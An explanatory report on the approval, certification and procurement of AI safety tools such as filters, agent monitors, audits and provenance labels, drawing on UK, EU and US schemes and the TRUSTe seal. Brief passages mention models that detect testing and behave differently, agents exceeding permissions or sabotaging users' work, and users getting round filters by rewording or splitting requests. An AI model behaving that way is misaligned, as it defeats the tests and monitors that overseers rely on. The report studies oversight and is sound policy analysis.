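# Approval and certification of AI safety tools, and how they affect adoption

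## What AI safety tools are and what it means to approve one

An AI safety tool is a method, product or service that people use to test, monitor, constrain or document an AI system to find or reduce its risks. Developers build many of these tools for their own use, and a separate industry sells them. British officials call this industry "AI assurance". *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market study by DSIT, then the UK's technology ministry, estimated that 524 firms supplied such goods and services in Britain, 84 of them specialists.

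Under an approval regime, a tool, tester or method needs a designated body's acceptance before people may use it, sell it or count it towards a legal duty. The body can be a regulator, a private certifier or an industry coalition. Medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants have long had such regimes. Those for AI safety tools are new and patchy, and the demand for approval comes from buyers who cannot easily judge the tools themselves. DSIT found that Britain had no system for checking whether the tools on sale could identify and reduce harm. Only 35% of the businesses it surveyed were familiar with red-teaming, one of the most common methods.

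### The main kinds of tool

The simplest tools are tests of what a model can do and what risks follow. A developer gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the answers, for example to see whether it could help a beginner break into a company's network. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, companies and governments rely partly on such tests in decisions about releasing a model. The report also cautions that tests become less informative once most models score near the top, and that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, after which their behaviour may differ from what users will see.

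Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave. Testers might spend a week trying to talk a bank's chatbot into revealing another customer's balance. Unlike a fixed test, red-teaming lets testers adapt their attacks as they go. But the outcome depends heavily on who is on the team, their instructions and how many rounds they run, so finding nothing does not show that the risk is low.

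While a system is in use, a content filter checks each request before it reaches the model, and often each answer before it reaches the user. It blocks harmful content, such as a request for instructions for making a nerve agent. Users sometimes get past the filter by rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. Monitoring software tracks a running system over time, not just one message at a time, and raises an alarm or intervenes when, for example, an AI customer-service agent starts granting refunds above its limit.

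Labels for AI-generated content help viewers find out where a picture came from. With Content Credentials, a camera or image generator attaches a record of origin to the file, and a newspaper's picture editor can read that record before publishing. A watermark, a signal hidden in the content itself, serves a similar purpose, though people can often remove or alter it.

Audits and safety cases draw on the results of the other tools. In an audit, reviewers check a system's performance or a firm's conduct against set criteria. For example, an outside firm may check a developer's records to see whether the developer ran the tests it promised in its own policy. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The maker of a driverless shuttle might argue that the shuttle is safe on one fixed route at low speed, and support each step with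 test results.

These tools differ in what an approver can certify. A filter is software with a version number, so two laboratories can test the same copy. A red-team exercise is skilled work that people do afresh each time, so an approver can certify little besides the people and their procedure.

### Four things a regime can approve

A regime can approve the tool itself, and the clearest example so far comes from content labels. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which develops the technical specification for Content Credentials, vets products and publishes a list of those that conform. It soft-launched this programme in June 2025, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares it to the programmes behind the Bluetooth and Wi-Fi marks.

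Approval can also apply to the tester, meaning the person or firm that uses the tools. *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security body CREST accredited its first ten providers of AI-enabled penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a computer system). These testers use AI but need not be testing it, so the example comes from a neighbouring field, but the act of approval is the same. California's auditor laws also focus on the tester. In the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), officials considered three routes: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. They put professionals first because they judged the market too immature for the other two, and they left the certification of AI products out of scope. Computer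 Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reports the next step, a consortium launched that June with BCS, the chartered institute for IT.

A duty to hire an outside tester can mean very little if nobody approves the testers. In September 2026 several large AI companies signed a White House accord that calls for outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord leaves open who qualifies, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. The gap she describes is real, though she runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules.

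The third thing an approval can cover is the developer's management process. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for organisations that build or use AI, covers how a firm assigns responsibility, manages risk and monitors its systems. A certificate under this standard applies to the organisation, so it is no evidence that a given filter works.

Finally, a regime can approve the AI system. Under the EU's AI Act, makers of high-risk systems must show that their systems meet the Act's requirements before selling them. They do this either by their own declaration or, in some cases, through an assessment by a "notified body", an independent assessor that a member state has designated.

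This report covers tools and testers. It discusses management processes and AI systems only where their approval decides which tools people use. In October 2026 the German certifier TÜV SÜD announced a partnership with QuantPi, whose platform tests AI systems and attaches statistical confidence limits to the results. QuantPi's chief executive described the arrangement as formal recognition of its evidence by a notified body for machinery. Both companies have a commercial interest in the partnership, and their announcement doesn't prove that the platform works well. But a robot maker who needs a certificate now has a reason to choose that platform over a rival whose results no certifier has agreed to accept, so a regime for approving machines has in effect approved a testing tool.

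### From standard to buyer

Most formal approval involves the same chain of bodies. Suppose a small company sells monitoring software that checks every action an AI agent takes inside a client's computer systems and stops any agent that exceeds its permissions. A hospital wants to buy a monitor like this, but nobody on its staff can tell a good one from a bad one.

The chain starts with a standard, an agreed written account of what a good monitor does or how to measure it. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) states that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". Monitoring needs both a standard for test methods and a standard for performance. The first would settle which recorded agent sessions to replay and how to count misses and false alarms. The second would set the pass mark, say 95 forbidden actions caught out of 100.

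The technical basis for certification is the weakest part for AI. Kuch and Kirmes, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, argue in *AI Certification* that the procedures are largely in place, but that experts have yet to agree on objective quantities to measure, validated tests for them, or the threshold at which a model counts as "robust". TÜV SÜD makes much the same complaint in its announcement, citing a shortage of established procedures, so the problem remained in late 2026. Other fields have had similar difficulty. The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation asked experts in fields from aerospace to bioethics about their own schemes and found that certification was consistently among the last parts of governance to mature (*Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains*, 2023).

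If the standard for monitors exists, somebody still has to turn it into a certification scheme, a set of rules that fixes which products it covers, which requirements apply and how to check them. A certifier that wants to run the scheme goes to an accreditation body, which in Britain is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines accreditation as an independent statement that a body which tests, inspects or certifies is competent, impartial and consistent in that work. UKAS examines the certifier and watches it carry out assessments, but does not test the monitor itself.

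The monitor's maker can now apply for certification. The certifier reads the design documents, has the replay tests run, reaches a decision and issues a certificate. ISO/IEC defines certification as a third party's statement that something meets specified requirements. The third party must be independent of the supplier and have no user interest in the product. A maker's statement about its own monitor is called a declaration, and testing by the hospital is called a second-party assessment. Every certificate has a scope, such as version 3 of the monitor used with one type of agent. The certifier repeats its checks periodically and can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

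Finally, the hospital's purchasing officer looks for the certificate or checks a pre-approval list, which is a published list of products, suppliers or methods that buyers or regulated firms may use without further vetting. She buys the monitor without repeating any of the earlier work. She has an assurance, but ISO/IEC note that such a statement gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself. If the monitor misses something, the hospital will have to rely on its contract and the general law.

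The chain already exists for age assurance, the tools that websites use to establish whether a visitor is a child. Biometric Update's *ACCS publishes conformity assessment requirements for age assurance standard* reports that the Age Check Certification Scheme has written the requirements for assessing products against an international standard, ISO/IEC 27566-1. UKAS has reviewed those requirements and cleared them as fit for accreditation, and any certifier with the right accreditation can now use them. The chain is also well advanced for management processes. In September 2025, UKAS had seven certifiers close to accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, including Desai's firm, and twelve more in the queue.

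Some approval regimes omit steps such as auditing. Applicants to the C2PA list sign a legal agreement, submit diagrams and documents, and answer questions from the programme's staff, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. But Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) explains that in the first phase makers assert for themselves that they meet the specification, because auditing was complex and the coalition wanted to start quickly. In ISO/IEC terms, the list therefore began closer to a register of reviewed declarations than to one of certified products, which a buyer who sees only the list could easily miss.

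### How much an approval counts for

How much a certificate matters depends on what happens to a firm that lacks it. The consequences are mildest when the certificate is voluntary. The British Standards Institution (BSI), a standards body that also sells certification, launched three AI assessment schemes in October 2026, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. One leads to a "Mark of Trust" for products that the law doesn't require to be assessed. A firm without the mark loses only whatever goodwill the mark would have earned it.

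Approval becomes stronger when buyers make it a condition of purchase. No law compels the supplier to get a certificate, but it cannot sell to those buyers without one. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the trade association techUK, reports that procurement teams are beginning to treat AI governance as a contractual obligation, while investors ask for assurance evidence and insurers weigh it in decisions about cover. For a small toolmaker hoping to sell to one or two large customers, such a condition may be as binding as a law.

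The strongest form is a legal requirement. Digital identity is a clear example from outside AI safety. Since 1 October 2026, the digital right-to-work and right-to-rent checks used by British employers and landlords have been legally valid only if a certified provider performs them. Biometric Update's *Kantara first accredited to certify UK digital ID providers to framework v1.0* adds that only one certifier was then accredited for the latest version of the rules. AI law is moving more slowly. The EU's requirements for one large group of high-risk systems, including biometric identification, now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. BSI wants to become a notified body for biometric systems, but so far it can offer only preparation for the formal assessment. Laws also differ in whether they specify the method a firm must use or only the result it must reach.

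### The two errors of vetting

Any approval regime will sometimes approve tools that do not work (false approvals) and reject or delay tools that do (false rejections).

A stricter approval regime can make approved tools more likely to work, but it can also reject more tools that work. Suppose 60 of the 100 monitors on the market work, and a regime examines them all, approving 48 of the working ones and mistakenly approving 4 of the other 40. A hospital that picks at random from the whole market gets a working monitor 60% of the time, while one that picks from the approved list gets one about 92% of the time. However, cautious buyers will avoid the 12 working monitors that the regime rejected. If the regime raises its bar and approves only 40 working monitors and 1 that doesn't work, the hospital's chance of getting a working monitor from the list rises to about 98%, but the number of working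 monitors rejected rises to 20.

Nobody has measured how often approval lets through bad AI safety tools or keeps out good ones, though there are hints about both. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, found that more than 38% of the AI governance tools it assessed mentioned, recommended or built in measures that could lead to harm. DSIT cites the figure as a reason for concern about quality. The figure covers tools in circulation rather than approved tools, so it suggests how much bad material vetting would have to catch. As a hint that approval can keep out good tools, the UK government points to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. Certification there took six months to a year on average, and many firms, presumably including some with sound products, stayed out because of the cost.

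False rejection is harder to see than false approval, partly because firms that never apply are not counted among the refusals. When an approved monitor fails, there is an incident, a victim and a certificate with somebody's name on it. When a good monitor never reaches the hospital, the harm it would have prevented looks like any other harm, and investigators have no reason to trace it back to an approval decision. Mistaken approvals are also easier to correct, because an approved tool builds up a record in use that can expose the mistake, while a tool that nobody may use builds up no record. Officials who will be blamed for false approvals but hardly ever for false rejections have a strong reason to set a high standard.

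New methods are the most exposed to this, because certifiers have no standard to test them against. A list that makes approved tools a safe choice for buyers also makes unlisted tools a risky one, however good they are. So the central question about these regimes is empirical: when does vetting increase the use of good tools, and when does it reduce it?

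## What vetting gives buyers, and when a certificate misleads

Without vetting, buyers may buy no safety tools at all. A hospital that can't tell a working monitor from a useless one will pay only what the average monitor is worth to it. If useless monitors bring that average below the price, the hospital buys nothing, and the makers of good monitors lose the sale too. Economists call the underlying problem adverse selection, which George Akerlof described in 1970 using the market for used cars. When buyers can't judge quality, sellers of bad goods are willing to sell at the going price, while sellers of good ones drop out.

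### How a certificate can open a market

Suppose 100 safety tools are on sale for $20,000 each, and 40 of them work. A working tool is worth $100,000 to a buyer. A failing one costs the buyer another $50,000 on top of its price, because they trust it and take risks they would otherwise have avoided. For a buyer who picks at random, a tool is worth $10,000 on average (40% of $100,000 minus 60% of $50,000). That is half the price, so nobody buys, even though each of the 40 working tools is worth five times its price.

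Cutting the price to $10,000 may make things worse, because a tool that works usually costs more to build than one that only appears to work. If half the makers of working tools can't cover their costs at the lower price and leave, only 20 of the remaining 80 tools work. The average tool then does $12,500 of harm, so a sensible buyer would refuse it even if it were free.

Suppose a certifier passes 90% of the working tools and 20% of the failing ones. Its list has 36 working tools and 12 failing ones, and a tool on it is worth $62,500 on average. Buyers come back, although the certifier hasn't improved any of the tools. But if the certifier passes 80% of the failing tools instead, the average value falls to about $14,300, which is below the price, and buyers leave again.

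| | Working tools | Failing tools | Share that work | Average value to a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No certifier | 40 | 60 | 40% | $10,000 |
| Careful certifier's list | 36 | 12 | 75% | $62,500 |
| Lax certifier's list | 36 | 48 | 43% | $14,300 |

The certifier doesn't need to be very accurate here, since buyers would still use its list if it let through as many as 41 of the 60 failing tools. But this depends on how much a failure costs. If a failing tool cost its buyer $250,000, as it might where the tool guards against a serious accident, a tool on the careful certifier's list would be worth only $12,500, and nobody would buy from that list either.

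The example also assumes that buyers know how often the certifier makes mistakes. If they wrongly believe that the lax certifier is careful, its certificate keeps the market open, and buyers lose about $5,700 on the average purchase compared with buying nothing.

### Whether buyers of AI safety tools have this problem

The best data on buyers come from DSIT's 2024 study of the British market, which drew on a survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries, 30 interviews and focus groups with 35 members of the public. Only 44% of the business leaders felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing rules, and limited understanding of assurance was one of the biggest reasons. Nearly all knew about risk assessments (98%) and performance testing (94%). Far fewer knew about bias audits (62%) or model cards (37%), which are short documents describing a model's purpose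 and limitations. People in the focus groups often didn't want the details. They looked for a familiar brand, a recommendation or a quality mark.

Buyers who look for a certification mark also have to judge how reliable it is. In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government found that some certifications for assurance skills existed, but that their quality was hard to establish and no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them.

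These findings fit the lemons story, but they don't prove it. The survey measured familiarity and comfort, not whether buyers could tell a good tool from a bad one or whether doubts about quality stopped them from buying. DSIT's explanation for weak demand is partly different. It says that many firms don't understand the risks of AI or the rules that apply to them, and that most firms that buy assurance do so to protect their reputation. A certificate helps a hospital that wants a monitor but can't choose one much more than it helps a hospital that sees no need for one. DSIT also estimated that possible demand exceeded current turnover by between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion, but that gap includes every reason for not buying, not just doubts about quality.

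Defence and security buyers seem closer to the example. Imperial College London found that they want assurance partly to check AI suppliers' claims, and that skills shortages in government lead them to hire outsiders. An organisation that hires a tester because it lacks the skills to test AI tools itself is badly placed to judge the tester. Assurance providers want vetting too. Most of those interviewed for DRCF's *Ensuring Trustworthy AI*, a study by a forum of British regulators, said that universally accepted standards and accreditation against them were important. Accreditation would help good providers stand out, though established ones might also welcome it as a barrier to newcomers.

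Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue more broadly that credible vetting increases use. They propose that independent auditors with access to confidential information check the safety claims of companies that build the most capable AI systems. A bank or ministry could then rely on a shared audit instead of investigating each developer itself. If something went wrong, the buyer could point to the audit as evidence that it had taken reasonable care, and insurers would have data to price the risk. They also expect adverse selection among developers, because a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one without paying for safety work, and customers can't tell the two apart until somebody checks.

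All of this is argument, because audits of the kind they propose did not yet exist when they wrote, so nobody could compare the sales of audited and unaudited systems. They do cite cases in which the British and American government AI institutes tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Those cases are evidence that outside testing can make a model safer, but not that it increases sales. Several contributors also work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI, and would gain from more auditing.

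Two historical cases give the adoption argument some support. Brundage and colleagues point out that aviation leaders backed the US Air Commerce Act of 1926, which made some certification compulsory, because they believed aircraft would not reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards. They also describe how, after the 2008 Chinese milk scandal, distrust spread to companies that were not at fault and could last for years. If AI safety tools work the same way, every toolmaker could lose customers after one badly mistaken approval, including those whose tools work.

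### How a veto produces evidence

The certifier discussed so far only sorts tools that already exist. A regulator that can keep a product off the market can also change what its maker does before selling it. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain how, using the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as their model. Under what they call "approval regulation", the regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may sell it.

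A regulator's veto gives toolmakers a reason to test. A toolmaker that can sell its monitor after a good demonstration has little reason to pay for a trial that might show the monitor missing half of what it should catch. Under a veto, it can't sell the monitor without running the trial. The regulator also probably sets a higher standard than the firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more and follows the regulator's methods more closely. Carpenter and Ezell take this from mathematical models of approval. They add that drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable company wants to stay on good terms with an agency that will judge its next drug. This incentive would be weaker for a toolmaker with only one product.

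Most of the cost to firms comes from the tests rather than the agency's decision. That cost makes sense only if the tests are informative. According to Carpenter and Ezell, this requires that the regulator can identify the product and the firm, has tests that measure the relevant risks, and can see what firms are developing and whether they run those tests. Drugs meet these conditions fairly well. Doctors know that a new drug may damage the liver and how to detect the damage, and trials include enough patients to estimate how often it happens.

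Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the most capable AI models meet the conditions yet, mainly because some of the possible harms have never occurred and nobody can put a probability on them. They stress that this doesn't show the conditions can't be met. The FDA began without a veto over new drugs, and the law did not require proof of effectiveness until 1962, after decades of progress in pharmacology and statistics.

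Some AI safety tools are easier to test than others. A certifier can measure a content filter's effectiveness fairly easily by sending it 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones, then counting how many harmful ones it lets through and how many harmless ones it blocks. The result holds only for the kinds of attack in the test, and it is less informative if the test set is flawed or outdated, but it still comes from a large sample with clear outcomes. It is much harder to measure how well a monitor would catch an AI agent deliberately sabotaging its user's work, because there are few real cases and the certifier has to stage them.

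Audits and other structured reviews are harder still. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, conclude that most existing methods for evaluating AI systems lack empirical evidence that they are usable and effective. By "effective" they mean that using the method causes the desired result, such as finding a fault that reviewers would otherwise have missed. They tried their own framework on two AI systems and interviewed six experts about it. The results were encouraging, but they call them early evidence, and a drug regulator would require much more before granting approval.

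How much of the testing a regulator can see also varies by tool. Drug companies must register a drug with the FDA before they study it in people, and hospitals, funders and outside scientists all see parts of the trial. A software company can run a test in private and leave no trace. Suppose a useless filter has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck. If its maker runs ten independent versions of the test, the chance of at least one pass is about 65%, and the maker can submit a passing result and leave out the others. With a filter, the certifier can solve this simply by testing a copy on cases the maker hasn't seen, so it doesn't need to monitor the maker's own testing.

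That remedy doesn't work for an audit or a red-team exercise, whose quality depends on what people did inside a developer's systems. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access and typically worked under confidential contracts, and published accounts often left out the methods. An approver would therefore have little basis for judging the work.

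A regulator with a veto also loses much of its leverage once it approves a product. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the follow-up research that companies promised for drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments. A toolmaker that promises to keep testing after certification will be similarly tempted to neglect that work.

### Web seals that marked out worse sites

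Voluntary certificates often come with no veto and little testing. The seals that websites used to reassure visitors in the 2000s show what can happen as a result. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, certified sites' privacy practices and let them display its seal. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy than those without it.

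He matched about half a million of the most popular sites, according to rankings from a large US internet provider, against TRUSTe's membership list. He judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software gave each site's sign-up form a fresh email address and counted the messages that followed. It also downloaded programs from the sites, installed them on isolated virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

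Of the 924 certified sites in the sample, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites. A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to carry it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman's figures imply the opposite, with about 0.17% of trustworthy sites carrying the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones.

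One innocent explanation is that sites with forms and downloads have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests, and their owners are also more likely to want a seal. Edelman therefore repeated the analysis using only sites with those features, and TRUSTe's members still did worse. The result also held when he controlled for traffic and for whether a site's address ended in .com or .org.

Light checking was part of the cause. According to Edelman, TRUSTe relied mainly on what sites reported about themselves, and some of its rules repeated what federal law or credit-card rules already required. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change its practices. TRUSTe also earned its fees from the sites it certified, so refusing a site cost it money.

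But light checking alone would only make a seal uninformative. For certified sites to be worse than average, worse sites must also be more likely to apply. Suppose all 60 makers of failing tools apply to the lax certifier in the example, but only 20 of the 40 makers of working tools do, because the others already have a good name and see no need. The certifier passes 48 failing tools and 18 working ones. Only 27% of the certified tools work, compared with 65% of the uncertified ones, so a buyer would do better to choose an uncertified tool.

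Visitors should eventually notice and stop trusting such a seal, after which no site would pay for it. Edelman suggests that this didn't happen because some users learn slowly or never learn. TRUSTe's earliest members were reputable companies, and later members could profit from the reputation those companies had given the seal. His figures fit this account. None of the 28 member sites in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 in January 2006. However, he had to judge the older members by their recent behaviour, so the trend is less certain than the main result.

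TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. It also said that one of the four bad sites Edelman had named was on the list only because of a database error and had never displayed the seal. Its strongest objection was that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. TRUSTe certified that a site disclosed how it used personal data and gave people a choice, and a site could do both and still send a lot of email. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed.

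Edelman concedes that the two standards differ, but argues that ordinary users see a seal as a general sign of good conduct. If so, TRUSTe's defence explains how the seal misled people even where TRUSTe followed its own rules. Buyers of AI safety tools could make the same mistake, for example by taking a certificate for a company's management process as proof that its filter works.

Later events also weakened TRUSTe's claim to be rigorous. The FTC (2015), the US consumer-protection regulator, alleged in its complaint that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) reported that TRUSTe would pay $200,000 to settle, and that its chief executive called the problems isolated and said the company had carried out its reviews in most cases. In 1999 the FTC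 had endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation.

Certification fared better at BBBOnLine, a rival privacy seal that examined applicants in more detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. About 1% of its sites in Edelman's sample (3 of 287) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites, but with so few sites the difference was not statistically significant. The extra checking also slowed certification, and the backlog of applicants gave sites that wanted a seal quickly a reason to choose TRUSTe. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates by its own count, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

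Edelman suggests making certifiers liable for their worst mistakes and making complaints about certified sites public. Liability would give a certifier a reason to refuse a doubtful applicant despite the lost fee, though it might also make the certifier wary of anything new. Published complaints would help only where users notice that something went wrong. People notice junk mail within days, but a hospital may never learn what its monitor missed. Edelman could expose the problem with TRUSTe's seal because SiteAdvisor had already tested the sites independently. Nobody appears to have tested AI safety tools on a similar scale, so a misleading certificate could go unnoticed for much longer.

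## Purchasing lists and tender rules

Governments can make approval a condition of purchase by buying only from an official list. The best-documented example is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which has vetted cloud services for US federal agencies since 2011. Many AI safety tools are cloud services, which run on the supplier's computers instead of the customer's. If a company hosts its agent monitor online, an agency will normally want the monitor to have FedRAMP approval before staff use it.

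FedRAMP's list strongly affects which safety tools agencies can use. But FedRAMP checks whether a service would keep government data secure, so a listing is no evidence that a tool finds risks such as misbehaving agents.

### From application to renewal

The supplier bears most of the costs, which begin before it applies. Its service has to meet federal security requirements, which can mean building a separate version for government. *Average FedRAMP authorization costs $2.25M* (Federal Times, 2016) reports figures that FedRAMP's director at the time collected from four suppliers that went through the programme's central board. On average, they spent $1.1 million on engineering, $400,000 on documentation, $500,000 on outside assessors and $250,000 on reviews and updates. Beyond that $2.25 million, they spent about $1 million a year on continuous security monitoring.

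Suppose a small company charges each agency $200,000 a year for its monitor. Approval would cost the company $5.25 million over three years, so it would need nine agencies paying from the first day just to recover that cost in the same period.

The figures are old, and three of the four suppliers sold computing infrastructure, which probably costs more to assess than a single piece of software. Better figures are scarce. *Cloud Security*, a 2024 report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found only limited data on costs after questioning six agencies and 13 suppliers. It recommended that agencies consistently track what they spend on sponsoring services.

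Suppliers on the older route usually relied on sponsorship, in which an agency agreed to review a supplier's security documents and grant the first authorisation. Later agencies could then use that authorisation too. According to Security Boulevard's *GAO Report Details FedRAMP ATO Challenges and Costs* (2024), agencies told GAO that they lacked the money and staff to sponsor suppliers, and that some suppliers didn't understand the process and had incomplete documents. A small supplier with no federal customers is most likely to drop out at this stage, because no agency has much reason to take on the work for it.

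If the supplier finds a sponsor, it pays an independent assessor to test the service's security. The cost probably depends more on the service's complexity than on its sales, so it is hardest on small firms. Fixing any faults the assessor finds takes more engineering, while the supplier has no federal income from the product.

The service then appears on the FedRAMP Marketplace, where other agencies can reuse the first agency's work. Reuse is supposed to be the main benefit of a shared list, but GAO's Dave Hinchman told Federal News Network that it wasn't working as well as people would like, and that GAO hadn't really been able to establish why. In May 2026, three months after certification, the Marketplace entry for an AI search service, FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*, showed one authorisation and no reuses. That may be an undercount, as FedRAMP admits it lacks good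 data on how widely agencies use its newer listings.

A listed supplier still has to win a contract, and the agency has to issue its own authorisation to operate. The supplier pays for its bid and the agency pays for its local review. A small firm that has spent its savings on approval can fail at this stage even if no one has rejected its product.

Suppliers also have to pay for continuous monitoring to stay on the list. In addition, FedRAMP emails each supplier's security contact every quarter to check that someone replies. In July 2026, 652 services passed this test and 10 failed despite four follow-up emails. FedRAMP began the process that leads to revoking the certification of those 10 (FedRAMP, 2026). The test seems cheap and useful, since an agency should worry about a supplier that ignores its security mailbox. For a small firm, the cost of monitoring is a much bigger obstacle than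 the email test.

### What the 20x reform changed

In March 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, announced a new route called 20x. It relies more on automation, replaces much of the written description of a service's security with measurements known as Key Security Indicators, and removes the need for a sponsor.

The sponsor rule seems to have kept out software closely related to AI safety tools. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that the largest category of submissions to the first pilot was governance, risk and compliance software, which organisations use to check that they are following rules. It credits the removal of the sponsor requirement with letting these tools in. The recap doesn't show how many vendors had looked for a sponsor and failed, but it is the most direct evidence available that a purchasing list had held back oversight tools.

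Opening the pilot also made more work for reviewers. Submissions ranged from very high quality to "terribly confusing", and 12 of the 26 had won a pilot authorisation by the end of September 2025, according to FedRAMP. The second pilot produced an initial 8 authorisations from 14 submissions, but FedRAMP (2026) had restricted who could apply. Applicants had to have passed the first pilot, be AI services that the government had prioritised, or meet a critical need, as compliance software did. The maker of an agent monitor would have had to meet one of these conditions or wait.

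Bennet (2026) reports in *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification* that FedRAMP finalised the 20x rules in June 2026. According to FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026), the year's consolidated rules will stay valid until the end of 2028, so suppliers can plan their spending without expecting new requirements before then.

Approvals rose sharply while FedRAMP was developing 20x. FedRAMP completed 49 authorisations in the 2024 fiscal year (MeriTalk, 2025) and 144 in the year to September 2025. An authorisation took over a year on average when the White House ordered an overhaul in July 2024, according to GSA (2025). Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) reports that a year later GSA estimated about five weeks.

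The new 20x route accounted for only a small part of these gains, though officials tend to present them as its success. Even if the 2025 total includes all 12 of the pilot's authorisations, the other 132 came through the older route. FedRAMP had cleared that route's backlog and cut its final review to under 30 days (FedRAMP, 2025). Much of the improvement therefore came from working through the queue faster under largely the same requirements. The 30 days also exclude suppliers' preparation time, which could be much longer.

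The new route's first full entry-level certificate came more than 17 months after the announcement. On 2 November 2026 FedRAMP celebrated the first full "Class C" certificate, roughly equivalent to the old "moderate" level, which went to Perplexity. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* reported seven entry-level "Class A" certificates by then, along with about 26 pilot certificates at higher levels. Nearly 100 more products had started the process.

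Class A, the entry-level certificate, could help small suppliers more than the faster reviews do. FedRAMP (2026) says the classes let a company increase its investment as agencies become interested, so a toolmaker can look for customers before paying for a higher level. Class A is therefore close to a provisional listing. It is too early to say whether agencies will buy from companies that have only Class A.

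The reform also changed what happens when a supplier alters an approved service, which matters a lot for AI safety tools because their makers have to respond to new attacks and new models. In the older process, described in FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, routine recurring changes were exempt from agency review and approval. A draft FedRAMP standard extended this exemption to most changes. Suppliers could make "adaptive" changes without asking, but would have to consult agencies before a "transformative" change to major functions.

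The current rules, set out in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification*, keep those categories and make the supplier decide which one applies. Only a move to a different certification class requires a new assessment. The maker of a monitor could probably add rules against a new attack as an adaptive change, while replacing the AI model inside the monitor looks more like a transformative one. This spares users a wait for approval. However, a supplier in a hurry has an incentive to describe a big change as a small one, and even an honest security notice gives little evidence of whether the new version catches as many dangerous actions as the old one.

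### What other government lists vet

GSA also runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts from which agencies can order directly. GSA added OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in August 2025 and Perplexity that November. *Perplexity becomes second AI platform cleared for FedRAMP prioritization* (Nazzaro, 2025) reports that Perplexity's service also got priority in the FedRAMP process. An AI company could therefore get help with both the contract and the security review, while suppliers of tools for testing AI models had no equivalent offer.

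A place on the schedule mainly establishes the supplier's identity, prices and terms. It doesn't mean that anyone has judged a model safe. *California's AI Executive Order Establishes New Trust and Safety Procurement Standards*, a note by the law firm Wiley, mentions that GSA has been drafting AI clauses for these contracts, so this may change a little.

Canada's federal government has kept a list of pre-qualified AI suppliers since 2019. It assesses each firm's experience with AI and approach to ethics, and sorts firms by the size of contract they can bid for. The list covers predictive modelling, machine interaction and the automation of cognitive work. A firm that sells testing or monitoring can qualify only by presenting its work under one of those headings.

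California is trying to vet suppliers' safeguards more directly. Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-5-26, signed in March 2026, gave two state departments 120 days to recommend new certifications for AI vendors. Companies would have to attest to and explain their policies, according to Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026). The order applies to companies that develop or deploy AI tools, and their statements would cover safeguards in three areas, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of California issued order on artificial intelligence procurement standards*.

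| Arrangement | What officials look at | Where AI safety tools fit |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Security of a cloud service | Hosted tools can apply, but nobody tests how well they find risks |
| GSA schedule | Supplier, price and contract terms | Agencies can buy them like other software |
| Canada's list | Firm's AI experience and ethics | No category of their own |
| California's order | Vendor's statement of its policies and safeguards | Vendors may need them to support their statements |

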